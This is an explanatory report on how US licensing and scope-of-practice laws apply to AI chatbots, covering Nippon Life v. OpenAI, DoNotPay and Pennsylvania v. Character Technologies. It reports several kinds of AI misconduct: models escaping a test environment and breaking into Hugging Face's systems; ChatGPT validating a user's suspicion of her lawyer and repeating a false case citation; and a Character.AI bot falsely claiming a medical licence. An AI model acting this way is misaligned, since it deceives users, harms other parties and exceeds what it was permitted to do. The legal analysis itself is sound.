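# How licensed professions use scope-of-practice rules against AI substitutes

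## What a professional licence reserves and who enforces it

A professional licence is a government's permission to do work that the law forbids to everyone else. In the United States, the states grant most licences, and each licence has a scope of practice, the set of tasks its holder may lawfully perform. The White House (2016) estimated that roughly a quarter of American workers held a licence. Every state licenses physicians and lawyers, but according to the National Conference of State Legislatures, only a few license florists or interior designers.

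Legislatures wrote these laws against human competitors such as quacks, unadmitted advocates and, later, banks that drew up wills for their customers. AI systems now do some of the same work directly for the public. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) cites two studies that found writing flagged as AI-generated in more than 18 percent of court filings by people without lawyers. Whether the company behind such a system breaks the law depends on what a licence reserves and who can enforce it.

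### Kinds of occupational regulation

Registration requires practitioners to put their names on an official list, usually without any test of skill. Certification adds a test and reserves a title for people who hold the certificate, but anyone may do the work. Licensing allows only licence holders to do the work. Milton Friedman drew these distinctions in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), and they remain standard, although statutes use the words loosely. The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022) attributes the difficulty of comparing states' rules to "variations in terminology".

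Under a certification law, a company could sell advice from a chatbot as long as it did not claim the professional title, whereas under a licensing law the advice itself may be the offence. The White House suggested that states replace some licences with certification, a proposal that the free-market R Street Institute welcomed in *New White House report gives states a license to deregulate*.

### The parts of a licensing law

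A licensing law defines a reserved act, a task that only a licence holder may lawfully perform for others. The New York State Education Department's *Article 131*, the state's medical practice act, defines medicine as "diagnosing, treating, operating or prescribing for any human disease", and also covers pain, injury, deformity and any physical condition. The definition does not mention payment or whether the diagnosis is correct.

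The lawyers' counterpart is section 478 of New York's Judiciary Law, published by the New York State Senate as *Practicing or appearing as attorney-at-law without being admitted and registered*. It forbids anyone without admission to "practice or appear as an attorney-at-law" in a court of record for "a person other than himself or herself", so people who argue their own cases commit no offence. The section does not define law practice outside the courtroom, which is typical. Rhode and Ricca (2014) found that a number of American jurisdictions prohibit the unauthorized practice of law (UPL) without defining it, while others define it circularly. The Texas definition, which the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Northern District of Texas reproduces in *Truth or Consequences*, covers any service "requiring the use of legal skill or knowledge" and leaves courts free to add acts that it does not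 list.

Most laws that reserve work to a profession also protect its title. Under Article 131, only a licensed or otherwise authorized person "shall practice medicine or use the title 'physician'". Section 478 covers "lawyer", "attorney", "counselor" and "equivalent terms in any language", if the person using them conveys the impression of being a legal practitioner. Someone can therefore break a title rule without giving any advice. Some unlicensed advisers also avoid the protected titles but do the reserved work anyway.

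Licensed professionals don't do all their work themselves, so the statutes specify who may help them. A New York hospital intern may practise medicine without a licence, but only "under the supervision of a licensed physician". Law students may do some of a lawyer's work when "acting under the supervision of a legal aid organization". The supervisor is responsible for the choice of helper. Under the New York State Senate's *Definitions of professional misconduct*, a physician commits misconduct by delegating a task to someone whom he or she has reason to know "is not qualified, by training, by experience, or by licensure" to do it.

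That list of misconduct also sets the grounds for discipline, which include gross negligence on a single occasion, ordinary negligence on more than one, practice beyond the authorized scope, and helping an unlicensed person do licensed work. For lawyers, *N.Y. Judiciary Law Section 90*, in Public.Law's edition, lets an appellate court censure, suspend or remove an attorney for "professional misconduct, malpractice, fraud, deceit" and other wrongs. The suspension order must forbid the lawyer from giving anyone "an opinion as to the law or its application", which is also something people ask chatbots for.

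Professional discipline works by threatening a person's licence, so the state uses criminal law and injunctions against people who don't have one. N.Y. Education Law Section 6512 makes the unlicensed practice of medicine a class E felony, the lowest grade of felony in the state.

### Who makes the rules and who enforces them

As is usual in the United States, the legislature defines the practice of medicine, and a board of practitioners helps the state run the licensing system. New York's board for medicine must have at least twenty physicians and two physician assistants. A separate board handles misconduct, and the New York State Senate's *State board for professional medical conduct; proceedings* requires at least 85 percent of that board's physician members to come from nominees of medical societies and similar bodies.

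State supreme courts regulate lawyers. They hold that this power belongs to them because the judiciary is a separate branch of government, and most hold that it includes the power to define the practice of law. In some states the bar association helps the court do this work. *Attorney Discipline Practice and Procedure*, for example, describes the State Bar of California as the administrative arm of the state's supreme court. Rigertas (2009), in *Lobbying and Litigating Against "Legal Bootleggers"*, contrasts law with medicine, where legislatures have split the work among doctors, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and others with different training and prices. Because courts hold this power over law, most legislatures cannot do the same there, and lawyers have kept nearly all of the work.

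Engstrom and Stone (2024) note in *Auto Clubs and the Lost Origins of the Access-to-Justice Crisis* that nurse practitioners in most states may diagnose and prescribe without a physician's supervision. Paralegals, their nearest legal equivalent, must work under an attorney. A few states have begun to loosen the restrictions on legal work. Alaska, Delaware and New Hampshire let nonlawyers help with certain claims, and Arizona and Utah allow some nonlawyer ownership of legal businesses. But a company that wants to change the rules for legal services must usually persuade a court made up of lawyers, whereas a medical company could lobby a legislature.

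Incumbents can also start cases. *N.Y. Judiciary Law Section 476-A* (Public.Law) allows the attorney general to sue over the unlawful practice of law. If the attorney general refuses, or does nothing for more than twenty days after a written request, a bar association may ask a court for permission to bring the civil suit in its own name.

### Why software fits badly

Section 478 applies to "any natural person", which means a human being rather than a company. Neither a language model nor the company that develops it is a natural person. A model also could not qualify for a New York medical licence, which requires a medical degree or its equivalent, a passed examination, a minimum age of 21, citizenship or lawful immigration status (with some waivers) and good moral character. So if a program produces a diagnosis, either the diagnosis is legally the act of some person or company, or nobody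 has practised medicine.

In the legal profession, a company often may not practise on any terms, a rule known as the corporate practice ban. The New York State Senate's *Corporations and voluntary associations not to practice law* (2014) forbids a corporation to "render legal services of any kind", with a fine of up to $5,000 for the corporation and a misdemeanour charge for officers or employees who take part. A corporation cannot avoid the ban by hiring lawyers, because the statute specifically denies a defence to officers or employees who are admitted attorneys. The statute exempts, among others, law firms that incorporate under the state's professional-corporation rules, organisations that serve the poor, and prepaid legal plans.

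A further exception lets a corporation supply information and clerical services to a lawyer who keeps "full professional and direct responsibility to his clients" for what it supplies. The same AI model can therefore be lawful to sell to a law firm but legally doubtful to sell to a tenant facing eviction.

Medicine has looser but related limits. Article 131 names certain non-profit insurers that may employ physicians to treat the people they cover, and the misconduct list forbids physicians to share fees with outsiders. The ban covers payments for "facilities, equipment or personnel services" that vary with the practice's income. On its face, it would prohibit a physician from paying a software vendor a percentage of each consultation fee.

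The choice of statute can be awkward, as in Illinois. The state's Attorney Act, from the mid-1800s, bars unlicensed persons from practising law, and a separate act of 1917 bars corporations. In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, still pending in October 2026, an insurer sued over help that ChatGPT allegedly gave a former claimant who was trying to reopen a settled case. The insurer relied on the Attorney Act, although Kalish calls the 1917 act the obvious fit.

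### Two explanations of licensing

One argument for licensing laws is that buyers often cannot judge quality before they buy. George Akerlof's "The Market for 'Lemons'" (1970) illustrates the problem with second-hand cars. In one example, the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly between 0 and 2. A buyer would value any given car at one and a half times that amount but cannot tell a good one from a bad one. At a price *p* below 2, owners offer only the cars worth less than *p* to them. The average car on sale is then worth *p*/2 to its owner and three-quarters of *p* to a buyer, who refuses to pay *p* for it. At a price of 2 or more, owners offer every car, but the average one is worth only 1.5 to a buyer. No cars are sold, even though each could have been sold at a price that left both sides better off.

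Akerlof mentioned the licensing of doctors, lawyers and barbers as one institution that counters this. Hayne Leland developed the idea in "Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing" (1979), showing that a legal minimum of quality can make buyers better off, especially where they care a lot about quality and better quality costs little to supply. He also warned that a profession allowed to set its own minimum will probably set it too high. The American Bar Association (ABA) gives the same basic justification for UPL rules. In a comment quoted by Rhode and Ricca, it says that limiting practice to lawyers "protects the public against rendition of legal services by unqualified persons". Rhode and Ricca add that the ABA does not examine in the comment how well the limit protects the public, or at what cost.

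The rival answer is that licensing serves practitioners. Friedman observed that members of an occupation regularly ask for licensing laws, while customers who have been cheated rarely do. George Stigler explained why in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971). Practitioners cannot keep rivals out on their own, but the state can do it for them. Each practitioner gains a lot from the resulting higher fees while each customer loses a little, so practitioners organise and customers mostly do not.

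The two accounts are hard to tell apart because both predict higher prices, since better service and scarce service both cost more. Both also allow for practitioners asking for the rule, because bad sellers hurt honest ones in Akerlof's market too. The useful difference is in what they predict about quality. If licensing solves the lemons problem, quality should rise with price, and injured customers should be among those asking for the law. If it mainly protects incumbents, price should rise and the number of sellers fall with no matching gain in quality, and the profession should want to exclude competent rivals as much as dangerous ones. The R Street Institute's summary of the research fits the second pattern, with prices 3 to 16 percent higher, fewer practitioners, and no effect on quality in occupations from floristry to teaching. But floristry is a poor guide to surgery, and studies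 of scope rules in health care are a more relevant test.

### From open practice to the bar's campaigns

For much of the nineteenth century many states let almost anyone practise law. In 1842 New Hampshire gave the right to every citizen over 21, and Indiana's constitution of 1851 extended it to every voter. States that did restrict practice were mostly concerned with appearances in court. In *Robb v. Smith* (1841) the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a brief signed by an unlicensed agent. The court made the quality argument well over a century before Akerlof, saying the restriction protected litigants against "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders".

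By the early twentieth century, lawyers faced new competition from title companies, which were taking over real estate work, and from banks and trust companies, which were settling estates. The Chicago Bar Association set up a committee on unlicensed practice in 1905, New York banned corporations from practising law in 1909, and the New York County Lawyers' Association set up its own committee in 1914. At a national conference of bar delegates in 1919, William Piatt of Missouri called for a clear line between trust business and law. He complained that the trust companies' advertising made lawyers look unbusinesslike and dishonest but, as Rigertas points out, he did not accuse the companies of doing the work badly.

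In the 1920s the bar asked legislatures to define law practice, and mostly failed. A Colorado bill came within a vote or two of passing, despite strong lobbying by trust companies. After the Depression cut lawyers' incomes, bar associations turned to the courts. They filed hundreds of lawsuits and now argued that legislatures had no constitutional power to define law practice. The courts largely agreed, and their present claim to define law practice dates from these cases.

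The defendants included automobile clubs, whose staff lawyers handled members' traffic charges and accident claims as part of the annual dues. The Chicago Motor Club dealt with 8,640 civil claims in 1931, and by its own count 99.2 percent of its claims involved less than $200. The Chicago Bar Association sued it that year. According to Engstrom and Stone, the association introduced no evidence at the hearing, not even of harm to members, and the commissioner who heard the case found that the club had "rendered valuable services to its members". The state's supreme court still ruled against the club in 1935.

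The bar had a better case against the banks. John G. Jackson, who chaired the ABA's committee on unauthorized practice from 1931 to 1934, set it out in *The Establishment of Cordial Relations Between the Bar and the Corporate Fiduciaries*. A bank that drafts a customer's will for free hopes to earn fees as executor, and the bank's lawyer can hardly advise the customer to choose someone else. Jackson's best example is a 1934 New York case. A woman with about $200,000 of shares in a Detroit bank asked a trust company to sell them and spread the money across safer investments. Lawyers she never met drew up a trust that let the company keep the shares and limited its liability if the shares lost value. The court ordered the document rewritten.

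That was real harm, but the lawyers who did it held licences. The problem was who employed them. A motor club settling a claim for a dented fender had much less reason to slant its advice, but the bar applied the same ban to both. The clubs' legal departments closed, while the banks negotiated. Bar and banking associations agreed on joint declarations of principle in more than 33 instances. The bankers' code accepted that trust companies should not practise law. Under the New Jersey declaration, lawyers promised not to dissuade a client from appointing a trust company unless they believed in good faith that it was the wrong choice. Title insurers did even better, as New York's ban on corporations practising law still exempts the deeds and mortgages they prepare when insuring a title.

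## When software's answer counts as practising law

UPL statutes rarely define the practice of law, so courts have had to separate it from things anyone may do, such as writing a guide to tenants' rights. Most ask whether the defendant gave legal information, which describes the law in general, or legal advice, which applies it to somebody's situation. For example, Norman Dacey, who was not a lawyer, wrote *How to Avoid Probate!*, a bestseller that consisted largely of forms for trusts and wills. The New York County Lawyers' Association tried to stop its sale, but in 1967 the state's highest court sided with Dacey. It adopted the view of a dissenting judge in the court below, who thought the essential part of legal practice was "the representation and the advising of a particular person in a particular situation".

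Unlike a book, a chatbot can apply the law to a user's situation as soon as she types in her own facts. The conversation can then move from information to advice without anyone at the company deciding that it should.

### A tenant's question in five steps

Illinois has a fairly typical test. Its supreme court's definition of law practice includes preparing court papers and legal instruments, managing cases and, "in general, all advice to clients" on legal matters. Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) quotes this definition in its complaint against OpenAI. Suppose a tenant in Chicago has withheld her rent because the boiler is broken. Her landlord serves a notice that gives her five days to pay, and she asks a piece of software what to do.

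Software is furthest from practising law when it gives only general information. For example, it might explain that an Illinois landlord must normally serve a five-day notice before suing over unpaid rent, and that a tenant who pays in full within the five days can stay. Anyone may publish that explanation because it is the same for every tenant.

Next, the software could give her a blank form, such as the one for entering an appearance in court. Courts have mostly let people sell blank forms with printed instructions. In *Florida Bar v. Brumbaugh* (1978), the Florida Supreme Court allowed Marilyn Brumbaugh, who ran a secretarial service, to sell divorce forms and type in what her customers had written down. She could not tell them which forms they needed or ask questions to find out. By that standard, UPL begins at the third step, when the software tells the tenant to file an answer and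 a counterclaim instead of a motion to dismiss, because choosing between those papers requires a judgment about her case.

Some courts might overlook help with choosing a form. Hardly any would let an unlicensed person take the fourth step, applying the law to the tenant's facts, for instance by telling her that she has a good defence because she complained about the boiler in writing before withholding the rent. The fifth step is drafting the answer for her to file. Brumbaugh could type her customers' words, but here the software generates the words, and court papers come first in the Illinois list. So for a human helper in Illinois, UPL clearly begins by the fourth step and arguably at the third.

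A chatbot can move from general legal information to offering to draft a claim in a few minutes. In *Containment and Counsel*, a podcast by two lawyers at the firm Paul, Weiss, Forrest and Caravello describe a tenant who wants her security deposit back. The chatbot starts with general information about deposits in her state. It then tells her what state law could entitle her to, says she has a significant chance of success on her facts, and finally offers to write the claim. Forrest and Caravello consider it unresolved whether any of this breaks rules against the unauthorised practice of law when no human adviser is involved.

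Pierga (2026), in *GPT, Esquire*, would instead look at whether the user would reasonably rely on the answer. She takes this test from *Togstad v. Vesely* (1980), in which the Minnesota Supreme Court held that a lawyer acquires a client whenever someone seeks and receives legal advice in circumstances where a reasonable person would rely on it. But *Togstad* was a malpractice case about whether a licensed lawyer owed a duty of care, and nobody doubted that he could practise. A reliance test would also reward companies for telling users not to rely on a product while building it to sound reliable. Eran Kahana, a lawyer whom Pierga quotes, would look at what a system "is built to do and what it is built to refuse". This suits chatbots better, since a developer can control refusals in a way that it can't control each answer, but no court has adopted this test.

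### Programs that filled in forms

Judges first had to decide in the 1990s where software crossed the line from legal information into legal advice. Markovich (2026), in *When technology & regulation clash*, places that software in a series that includes self-help books, the document company LegalZoom and generative AI, with regulators asking each time where that line falls.

Parsons Technology sold Quicken Family Lawyer, a program with more than a hundred legal forms, from leases to wills. Customers could choose a form themselves or answer a few questions and let the program mark the suitable ones. The program then asked further questions and adapted the form to their answers. The Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee, which the Texas Supreme Court appoints, sued the company. In January 1999 a federal judge in Dallas ruled for the committee and banned the program from sale in Texas. Parsons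 argued that it had no personal contact with its customers, but the judge held that the Texas statute did not require any. He considered the program more than a form book with instructions because it adapted the documents to the user and Parsons vouched for their accuracy on the packaging.

The ban lasted a few months. The Texas legislature amended the definition of law practice to exclude books, forms, software and websites if they state clearly and conspicuously that they are not a substitute for a lawyer's advice. The federal appeals court then vacated the judge's ruling. The amendment sets no standard of quality, so a program that writes bad wills is lawful if it displays a prominent warning, and even a good program may be unlawful without one.

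In *In re Reynoso* (2007), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the operator of a website that prepared bankruptcy petitions had practised law without a licence under California's rules. Jayson Reynoso had paid $219 to use the site. The operator advertised its program as an expert system that knew the law, and offered customers advice on loopholes. The program decided where in the petition each piece of information belonged, chose which property the customer could keep from creditors, and added the legal citations. The operator argued that customers prepared their own petitions and that it merely owned the software they used. The court rejected this argument and described the service as personalised counsel, "albeit automated". But the judges limited their holding to the facts of the case, and the boastful advertising was an important one.

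In *Janson v. LegalZoom* (2011), a federal judge refused to dismiss before trial Missouri customers' claims that LegalZoom's online document service was the unauthorised practice of law. The customers had bought wills and company documents from its website. Each answered a questionnaire in which earlier answers determined later questions, and software put the answers into a template. Employees then checked the document for spelling, consistency and completeness, and posted it to the customer. LegalZoom argued that the service was only a do-it-yourself kit in a newer form. The judge accepted that LegalZoom could sell blank forms, but said the questionnaire service was different because a kit leaves the customer to do the work, whereas LegalZoom promised to prepare the document. She saw little difference between the questionnaire and a lawyer's interview with a client. She attributed the preparation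 to people, writing that "A computer sitting at a desk in California cannot prepare a legal document" unless a human programs it with legal principles from Missouri. LegalZoom settled before trial, so no jury decided the case.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice reached the opposite result on a product of nearly the same design. The publisher Wolters Kluwer ran Smartlaw, a website that asked customers questions and assembled a contract from prewritten passages. The Hamburg bar association sued, winning in a lower court in Cologne but losing on appeal. In September 2021 the Federal Court ruled for the publisher. German law restricts work on another person's specific affairs that requires a legal examination of the individual case. The court found that Smartlaw's writers had prepared the passages in advance for typical situations, without any particular customer in mind. Smartlaw was therefore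 closer to a book of forms, and its customers did not expect anyone to have examined their case.

The German and Missouri courts disagree about whether answering a fixed set of questions makes a document personal. With a chatbot there is less room to disagree. Nobody wrote ChatGPT's reply to the Chicago tenant in advance for typical tenants, so OpenAI can't use the German publisher's best argument. But nobody programmed ChatGPT with legal principles for her situation either, and the Missouri judge relied on such programming to connect the computer to a human who could break the law. A court that wants to hold an AI company responsible has to find some other connection.

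### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

The first big test of the question began with a disability claim by Graciela Dela Torre, who was insured by Nippon Life Insurance Company of America through her employer, Nippon Express USA. The insurer accepted her claim for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow in 2019 but stopped paying in November 2021. She hired lawyers, sued, and settled on 2 January 2024. In return for a payment, she released the insurer from all claims connected with the policy and agreed to a dismissal "with prejudice", which meant she could not bring the case again.

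A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening the case. He replied on 7 January 2025 that she had signed a release and it was too late. According to Nippon Life Insurance Company of America, she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT, asked whether he was gaslighting her, and was told that he was. She fired her lawyers and turned to the chatbot for help reopening the case.

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 60(b) lets a party ask a court to set aside a final judgment on certain grounds, including new evidence and fraud by the other side. Dela Torre allegedly used ChatGPT to draft a motion on those two grounds, arguing that her own lawyers had pressed her to sign a blank signature page. The court denied the motion on 13 February 2025, saying that her "second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". By then she had started a second suit against two other companies, and in March she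 added Nippon to it.

The insurer says ChatGPT drafted or helped to draft everything she filed. In the first case, the insurer counts 21 further motions, a subpoena and eight notices. In the second, it counts 44 motions and similar requests, plus 14 requests for "judicial notice", which ask a court to accept a fact without proof. These add up to 88, with one document counted twice, but Houston Harbaugh's *When the Chatbot Reopens a Closed File*, a commentary from a law firm that represents insurers, reports that Nippon's later brief puts the total at over sixty. One filing cited *Carr v. Gateway* as a 2013 federal decision from South Carolina. The Illinois Supreme Court decided a case called *Carr v. Gateway*, about an arbitration clause, in 2011, but the citation in the filing leads to unrelated employment cases. When Nippon's lawyers asked ChatGPT about the case, it repeated the false citation.

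Nippon sued OpenAI's foundation and its operating company on 4 March 2026, in the federal court in Chicago. It makes three claims under Illinois law:

- **Interference with a contract.** OpenAI, through ChatGPT, induced Dela Torre to break the settlement.
- **Abuse of process.** OpenAI aided a campaign of filings whose real purpose was revenge.
- **Unlicensed practice of law.** OpenAI gave legal advice and drafted court papers in Illinois without a licence.

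It asks for $300,000 for its legal costs, $10 million in punitive damages, a declaration that OpenAI broke the Attorney Act, and orders forbidding the company to help Dela Torre or to practise law in Illinois. Because the state defines practising law so broadly, the order against practising it could force ChatGPT to refuse the Chicago tenant's question from the third or fourth step onwards.

Nippon sued under the Attorney Act rather than the 1917 ban on corporate practice, but this affects who is covered less than one might expect. The Attorney Act begins "No person shall", and OpenAI argues that ChatGPT isn't a person. But the defendant is OpenAI, and Illinois law generally allows "person" to include a corporation. In 1933 the state's supreme court also punished a corporation for practising law, in the case from which Nippon takes its definition. The choice does make Nippon's job harder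 in one respect, because the parties are now arguing about whether software can do what an unlicensed individual does. Under the 1917 act, Nippon could have argued simply that a company was supplying legal services.

OpenAI filed its motion to dismiss on 15 May 2026, asking the judge to end the case without hearing evidence. Nippon answered on 3 July. Houston Harbaugh reports that Judge John Kness then put the motion on hold while the court considered whether to reassign the case as related to Dela Torre's own. Mealey's reported in early August that Nippon had asked to file a further brief (*Insurer Wants More Briefing After It Says Posthack Comments Show ChatGPT Intent*, 2026). The case was still pending on 9 October 2026, with no reported ruling on the motion.

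### The tool defence

OpenAI's central argument is that ChatGPT is a tool that predicts words. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* quotes its statement that ChatGPT "neither has nor uses any degree of legal knowledge or skill". The wording is close to a 1931 Illinois definition, which covers advice or services by "any person, firm or corporation" that require "any degree of legal knowledge or skill". But that definition applies when the service requires skill, even if the provider has none. Licensing laws exist to stop such unskilled providers.

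The argument is stronger against the other two claims, because they depend on knowledge and intent. To win on interference, Nippon has to show that OpenAI knew about the settlement and intentionally induced a breach. Nippon says OpenAI knew because Dela Torre told ChatGPT and, as Kalish reports, because the company monitors chats. If that were enough, OpenAI would know the contents of every contract users paste into ChatGPT. Nippon also relies on work by legal scholars at Stanford, who find that AI agents behave in ways the law usually associates with intent, such as persisting and adapting without human correction. OpenAI replies that the question is whether the AI "desired" the outcome.

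Nippon's request for another brief concerned a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI afterwards described the models as "hyperfocused" on their goal and willing to go to extreme lengths. That description is hard to reconcile with the company's position in court that its product is a word predictor. But the incident is weak evidence about Dela Torre's conversations, which began eighteen months earlier with a different system that was answering a user's questions and had no test to cheat on.

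A simpler problem with the inducement claim is that, by Nippon's own account, Dela Torre wanted to challenge the settlement on 3 January 2025, before she asked ChatGPT anything about it. The chatbot may have strengthened her wish and certainly made it cheaper to act on, but it did not give her the idea. Nippon also says that she acted out of "sustained animosity", which fits the abuse-of-process claim better than the inducement claim. Dela Torre, who is not a party to the OpenAI case, filed a notice in it in July 2026 accusing Nippon of portraying her as vengeful in one court and as an "induced victim" in another.

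Nippon's better argument is that manufacturers are responsible for their tools. Houston Harbaugh lists the precedents Nippon cites. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a court let job applicants pursue the maker of hiring software as an agent of the employers who used it, and in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, another court treated a chatbot app as a product for which its maker could be liable. *MDY v. Blizzard* concerned a program that played a video game automatically, in breach of the players' contracts with the game's publisher. That case is less helpful to Nippon than it looks, because the appeals court sent the interference claim back for trial and the program had little use apart from breaking the game's rules, whereas people use ChatGPT for many purposes.

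The Illinois case on Nippon's list, *Mallen v. Myinjuryclaim.com*, is closer, because the defendant's website wrote personalised demand letters for people to send to insurers. But the plaintiff was a law firm, and one of OpenAI's defences is that only licensed attorneys may bring a private claim for unlicensed practice in Illinois. If the judge agrees, he can dismiss the UPL claim without deciding whether ChatGPT practised law.

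Several of OpenAI's other defences would also leave that question open. It argues that Illinois does not allow interference claims based on conduct in an earlier lawsuit, and that conduct in litigation is privileged. It says that abuse of process requires misuse of a court's coercive powers, such as an arrest or a seizure, and that filing many motions is not enough. Nippon's strongest example is therefore probably the subpoena, which demanded documents within five days in a case the court had already closed. OpenAI also denies that challenging a release breaches it. A release normally gives the insurer a defence if the claimant sues again, but that differs from a promise never to sue, so this argument depends heavily on the wording of the settlement.

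Kahana thinks the UPL claim raises the wrong question. In Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*, he argues that the other two claims don't require a court to find that an AI can practise law, only that OpenAI's system foreseeably produced meritless filings that harmed somebody else. But that describes a negligence or product-liability case. Nippon pleaded neither, and the claims it did bring require more than foreseeability.

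### A litigant's right to help

OpenAI has another argument that doesn't depend on what a language model is. It told the court that Dela Torre could lawfully represent herself and "was entitled to use ChatGPT as a tool to do so". According to Mealey's, in *OpenAI Says Law, Privilege Bar Insurer's Pro Se Legal Advice Suit* (2026), OpenAI concludes that Nippon should complain about Dela Torre rather than ChatGPT.

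Nobody disputes that Dela Torre could represent herself. People have had a statutory right to conduct their own cases in federal court since 1789. But UPL laws exempt the litigant, not whoever helps her. Kalish points out that a friend without a licence who gave Dela Torre the same help would plainly have broken the law. Publishers of law books don't break it when a litigant uses their books, because they never advise anyone in particular. Her right to represent herself doesn't protect them and wouldn't protect OpenAI, so the company still has to show that ChatGPT's answers were information rather than legal advice.

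OpenAI could reply that a right to represent oneself is of little use to someone who can get no help. The US Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Johnson v. Avery* (1969). Tennessee had forbidden prisoners to help one another with legal petitions, and the Court held that the state could not enforce the ban unless it gave prisoners a reasonable alternative. Otherwise, many illiterate prisoners would have had no way to reach a court. The non-profit Upsolve has made a related argument under the First Amendment, for volunteers who advise people on debt lawsuits. The tenant facing eviction without a lawyer could also argue this. Dela Torre could not, at least at the start, because she had a lawyer who had correctly answered her question by email.

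That answer was no, and telling clients no is a large part of a lawyer's job. In Law360's *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use*, Angela Tripp of the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, says that legal aid lawyers spend all day telling people "No, you can't do that", and that AI struggles with this because it "wants to see that everything is possible". Nippon alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep users engaged. Proving that would show that OpenAI had a financial interest in giving the wrong advice, as the trust company did in the 1934 case.

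The injury here is unusual for a UPL case, though, because the complaint comes from Dela Torre's opponent, whose lawyers had to answer the filings. Dela Torre, who received the advice and whom the rules are meant to protect, has called ChatGPT "a tool specifically designed to help individuals like [her]". Judges already have ways to deal with such filings. Pierga notes that a Missouri appeals court fined a self-represented litigant $10,000 over invented cases, and a federal court in Michigan fined another litigant $2,900. In January 2026 the Seventh Circuit, whose rulings bind the Chicago court, declined to punish a self-represented man for suspected AI errors but warned that such litigants must still "shoulder responsibility" for accuracy. Fines of this size wouldn't cover Nippon's $300,000, and Dela Torre, who describes herself as poor, probably couldn't pay that much.

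OpenAI also relies on its terms of use, in which users agree not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice. Nippon says that until 29 October 2025 the terms did not forbid using ChatGPT for legal advice, and many of Dela Torre's filings predate that. Kahana dismisses the change as a disclaimer that shifts blame to users without altering what the system does. In Texas a disclaimer might be enough if a court treated a chatbot as software under the 1999 amendment and found the warning conspicuous. The Illinois Attorney Act has no such exception.

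### Suing over the advertising

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, brought its case against DoNotPay without addressing whether the company's software was practising law. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". It told customers they could sue for assault without a lawyer and generate valid legal documents in no time, and its founder talked of replacing the $200 billion legal industry. The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer, and had not employed lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. The FTC announced a settlement in September 2024 and made the order final in early 2025. DoNotPay had to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It may no longer claim that its service performs like a professional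 unless it has evidence.

The order does not prohibit DoNotPay from drafting demand letters or answering legal questions, and the FTC did not need to prove that it had done either unlawfully. Federal law treats an advertising claim as deceptive if the seller had no reasonable basis for it, so the lack of testing was enough. A company can therefore make the claim lawfully if it tests the product and shows that it works. Showing that the product works is no defense under UPL law, which an unlicensed adviser breaks even by giving excellent advice.

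MillerKing, a small Illinois law firm, also sued DoNotPay in 2023 for practising law without a licence and for false advertising. A federal judge in southern Illinois dismissed the case because the firm could not show that it had lost any clients or suffered other concrete harm. Nippon can point to its legal bills as concrete harm.

The weakness of the FTC's approach is that it covers only what a company claims. DoNotPay called its product a lawyer, whereas OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT doesn't replace one. If a chatbot gave terrible legal advice but its maker advertised it modestly, the FTC might have little basis for a case under this theory. The ban on untested claims also wouldn't have helped Nippon, which never bought anything from OpenAI.

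### What bars have said about public chatbots

Bar associations have written a lot about AI, nearly all of it for lawyers. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) requires lawyers to understand the AI tools they use, protect clients' confidences and check the output. Ethics opinions from Texas and Oregon in 2025 address similar topics. Pierga notes that this guidance does not bind people who represent themselves, and in April 2026 she described formal rules for their use of AI as sparse.

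The Florida Bar came closer to the issue in 2024, when it warned law firms that chatbots on their websites might end up giving legal advice to prospective clients if they were too welcoming. Unlike OpenAI, a firm that runs such a chatbot has a licence it could lose. Kahana expects the Nippon case to force courts and regulators to define a safe harbour for legal AI, which "neither Congress nor the ABA" has produced.

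Some courts have offered the public chatbots of their own. The federal court for northern New York has a virtual assistant that answers questions and guides litigants through its procedures, and Alaska's court system has worked with the company LawDroid on a chatbot for people without lawyers. The Alaska courts also tell their clerks and librarians to accept that litigants use AI and to direct them to reliable court resources without talking down to them.

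## Chatbots that claim to be licensed professionals

A title rule forbids unlicensed people to claim a licence or use a protected title. If a chatbot tells a user that his symptoms suggest depression, that statement alone may be an offence where the law reserves diagnosis to physicians. The company breaks a title rule only if the chatbot also claims to be a psychiatrist. The FTC lets DoNotPay compare its product to a lawyer if it has evidence, but testing could not make a chatbot's claim to be a licensed psychiatrist true, because states license only people.

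Legislatures often use one statute both to reserve acts for licensed professionals and to restrict what other people claim. Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act forbids anyone but a medical doctor to practise medicine, to purport to practise it, or to "hold forth" as authorised to practise, whether through a title such as "physician" or in some other way. The first prohibition makes practising medicine a reserved act. The other two restrict claims, and Pennsylvania relied on them when it sued a chatbot company in 2026.

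### Pennsylvania v. Character Technologies

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, where users design chatbot characters and talk to those made by others. It has more than 20 million monthly users. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), filed against the company in the Commonwealth Court on 1 May, describes what one of the department's investigators found. Working in Harrisburg, he opened a free account with his government email address, created a character of his own to talk through, and searched for "psychiatry". From the many results he picked Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." By mid-April the site had recorded about 45,500 user interactions with Emilie.

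The investigator wrote that he had been feeling sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. The character mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. He asked if it could do the assessment itself, to see whether medication might help. It replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor." It also claimed to have attended medical school at Imperial College London, practised for seven years and registered with Britain's General Medical Council. When he asked about Pennsylvania, it said it was licensed there too, mentioned "a stint in Philadelphia" and gave the licence number PS306189, which does not match any valid Pennsylvania medical licence.

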